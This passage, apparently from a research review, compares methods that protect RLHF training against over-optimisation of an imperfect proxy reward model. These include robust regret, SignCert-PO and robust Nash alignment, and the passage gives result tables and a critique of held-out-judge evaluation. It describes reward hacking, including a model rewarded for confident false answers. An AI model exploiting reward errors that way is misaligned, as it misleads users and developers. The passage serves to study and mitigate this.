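Wang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The proxy had about 184 million parameters and agreed with a larger held-out reward model on 85.7% of pairs. They trained each method with five random seeds. For each method, the table shows the highest average improvement measured by the held-out model and the proxy's estimate at the same point.

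| Method | Held-out reward at its peak | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Robust regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

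Training for the worst-case value did worse than training with no protection. The ensembles and two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation also did worse than GRPO and PPO. Only the full version of robust regret improved on ordinary training.

The gap between 1.43 and 0.79 may overstate the benefit of regret itself. The researchers searched many settings to choose the budget rule for their best version and how it shares the bonus, while the worst-case-value method appears to have used a fixed budget. The simpler regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one response, still beat worst-case value, 1.17 to 0.79, but it didn't beat GRPO.

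Peak reward also favors methods without protection, because it assumes that the developer stops training at the best moment, which requires access to the held-out judge. A cautious method might have a lower peak but decline more slowly afterwards, and a developer who can't see the true reward could reasonably prefer it. On this benchmark, performance could deteriorate under every method once the model moved too far from its starting point.

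The advantage of robust regret depended on the proxy's quality. With a larger proxy that agreed with the held-out model on 95.2% of pairs, all methods performed similarly, because there was little error to protect against. With an untuned proxy that agreed on 73.6%, over-optimisation was more severe. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method helps most when the proxy is informative but imperfect.

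### A separate worst case for each response

Ono and colleagues also keep the proxy's useful information, but ask which of its judgements are fragile. GRPO-style training makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. A reward model error does the most damage when it puts a response on the wrong side of that average.

A reward model typically turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and computes a weighted sum of them. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights would have to move before a response crossed the average:

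radius = |score − average score| / distance between its features and the average features

They then multiply the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of the error they want to guard against. Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average, but the first has features at a distance of 1 from the average and the second at a distance of 5. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its influence. The second has a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely even though the proxy rates it above average.

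SignCert-PO assumes a separate worst case for every response, much as the step-by-step robot in Lavaland did for every cell. Ono and colleagues show that a single worst case for all responses adds the same correction whether the proxy's rating of a response is robust or fragile.

The experiments compared several methods on summarising posts and following general instructions. A larger model judged how often the outputs beat a human-written reference.

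| Method | Summaries: Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Instructions: Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
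| AdvPO, one worst case over a confidence region | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble penalty lowered the win rate on all four summarisation tests compared with Dr.GRPO. It raised the win rate on instructions, but only roughly back to the language model's original performance, which ordinary training had reduced. Each ensemble used three smaller reward models to keep the comparison fair. Using larger reward models didn't improve the ensemble's result with Pythia 1B.

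SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was small or was trained on few comparisons. With Qwen 3B on summaries, its lead over Dr.GRPO was within the variation between runs. Some of the other figures come from a single run.

SignCert-PO also still needed the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues made that penalty very small, the true reward collapsed with both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports the opposite for a method that retrains the proxy itself to give pessimistic scores. A language model trained on those scores did better without a KL penalty than with one, and ended up far from where it started. Pessimism can therefore sometimes replace the limit on how far a model moves, but whether it does evidently depends on where the designer applies it.

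### Uncertainty about the comparisons

A single reward function can't represent every pattern of preferences. A group might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, if its members care about different things. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the probability that people prefer one response to another, for each pair of responses, instead of a reward function. The uncertainty set contains every table of these probabilities within a chosen KL divergence of the estimated table. The language model is trained to maximise its lowest win rate against any competitor under any table in the set, again with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

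Suppose people preferred A to B in 52% of comparisons, and the set allows any rate from 48% to 56%. Without the penalty, a model that always gives A could win only 48% of the time against a competitor that always gives B. A model that gives A 75% of the time wins at least 48.5% of the time against any competitor, while an even split guarantees only 47%. The best split is 75% A, as in the example with scores of 2 and 1. With two responses, maximising the lowest win rate against any competitor is the same as minimising the largest regret, because both compare the model with the best alternative.

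Ahmed and colleagues tested their method in small games where they could calculate the worst case. On every prompt, the method improved the worst case compared with a version that treated the estimated table as correct. Other language models acting as judges preferred the method's summaries in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues note that these experiments illustrate the method but don't verify its guarantee.

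The annotators who compare responses may also differ from the model's users. If 80% of annotators like short answers but only half of users do, a reward model can predict the annotators' choices perfectly and still mislead the developer about what users want. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train for the worst case over populations close to the one that supplied the data. They prove that under certain conditions, including linear rewards and adequate coverage of the possible responses, the squared error in the model's parameters falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. Non-robust training has the same rate, so protection against such shifts need not require orders of magnitude more data. They also report better results than earlier robust methods on new mixtures of preferences.

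### What a held-out judge can't detect

The experiments by Gao et al., Wang et al. and Ono et al. all use another model as the standard of true quality. This makes it possible to measure over-optimisation cheaply and precisely, but a single known reward function then produces all the labels, so the proxy can be wrong only by failing to imitate that function.

In their main test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the proxy on 20,000 pairs labelled by the held-out judge. They also used the judge to help set the initial error budget and choose the other settings, though it never scored responses during training. Ono and colleagues likewise chose the settings for every method by the judge's win rate. A developer working with real people can't look up the true reward to decide how large the set should be.

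These tests therefore measure robustness to estimation error, not to a wrong account of how people's choices relate to their values. The judge in Wang and colleagues' test learned from human comparisons. If the people making those comparisons favoured confident answers, true or not, the judge could have learned the same preference and passed it on to the proxy through its labels. Both would then give higher scores to a language model that gave more confident false answers.
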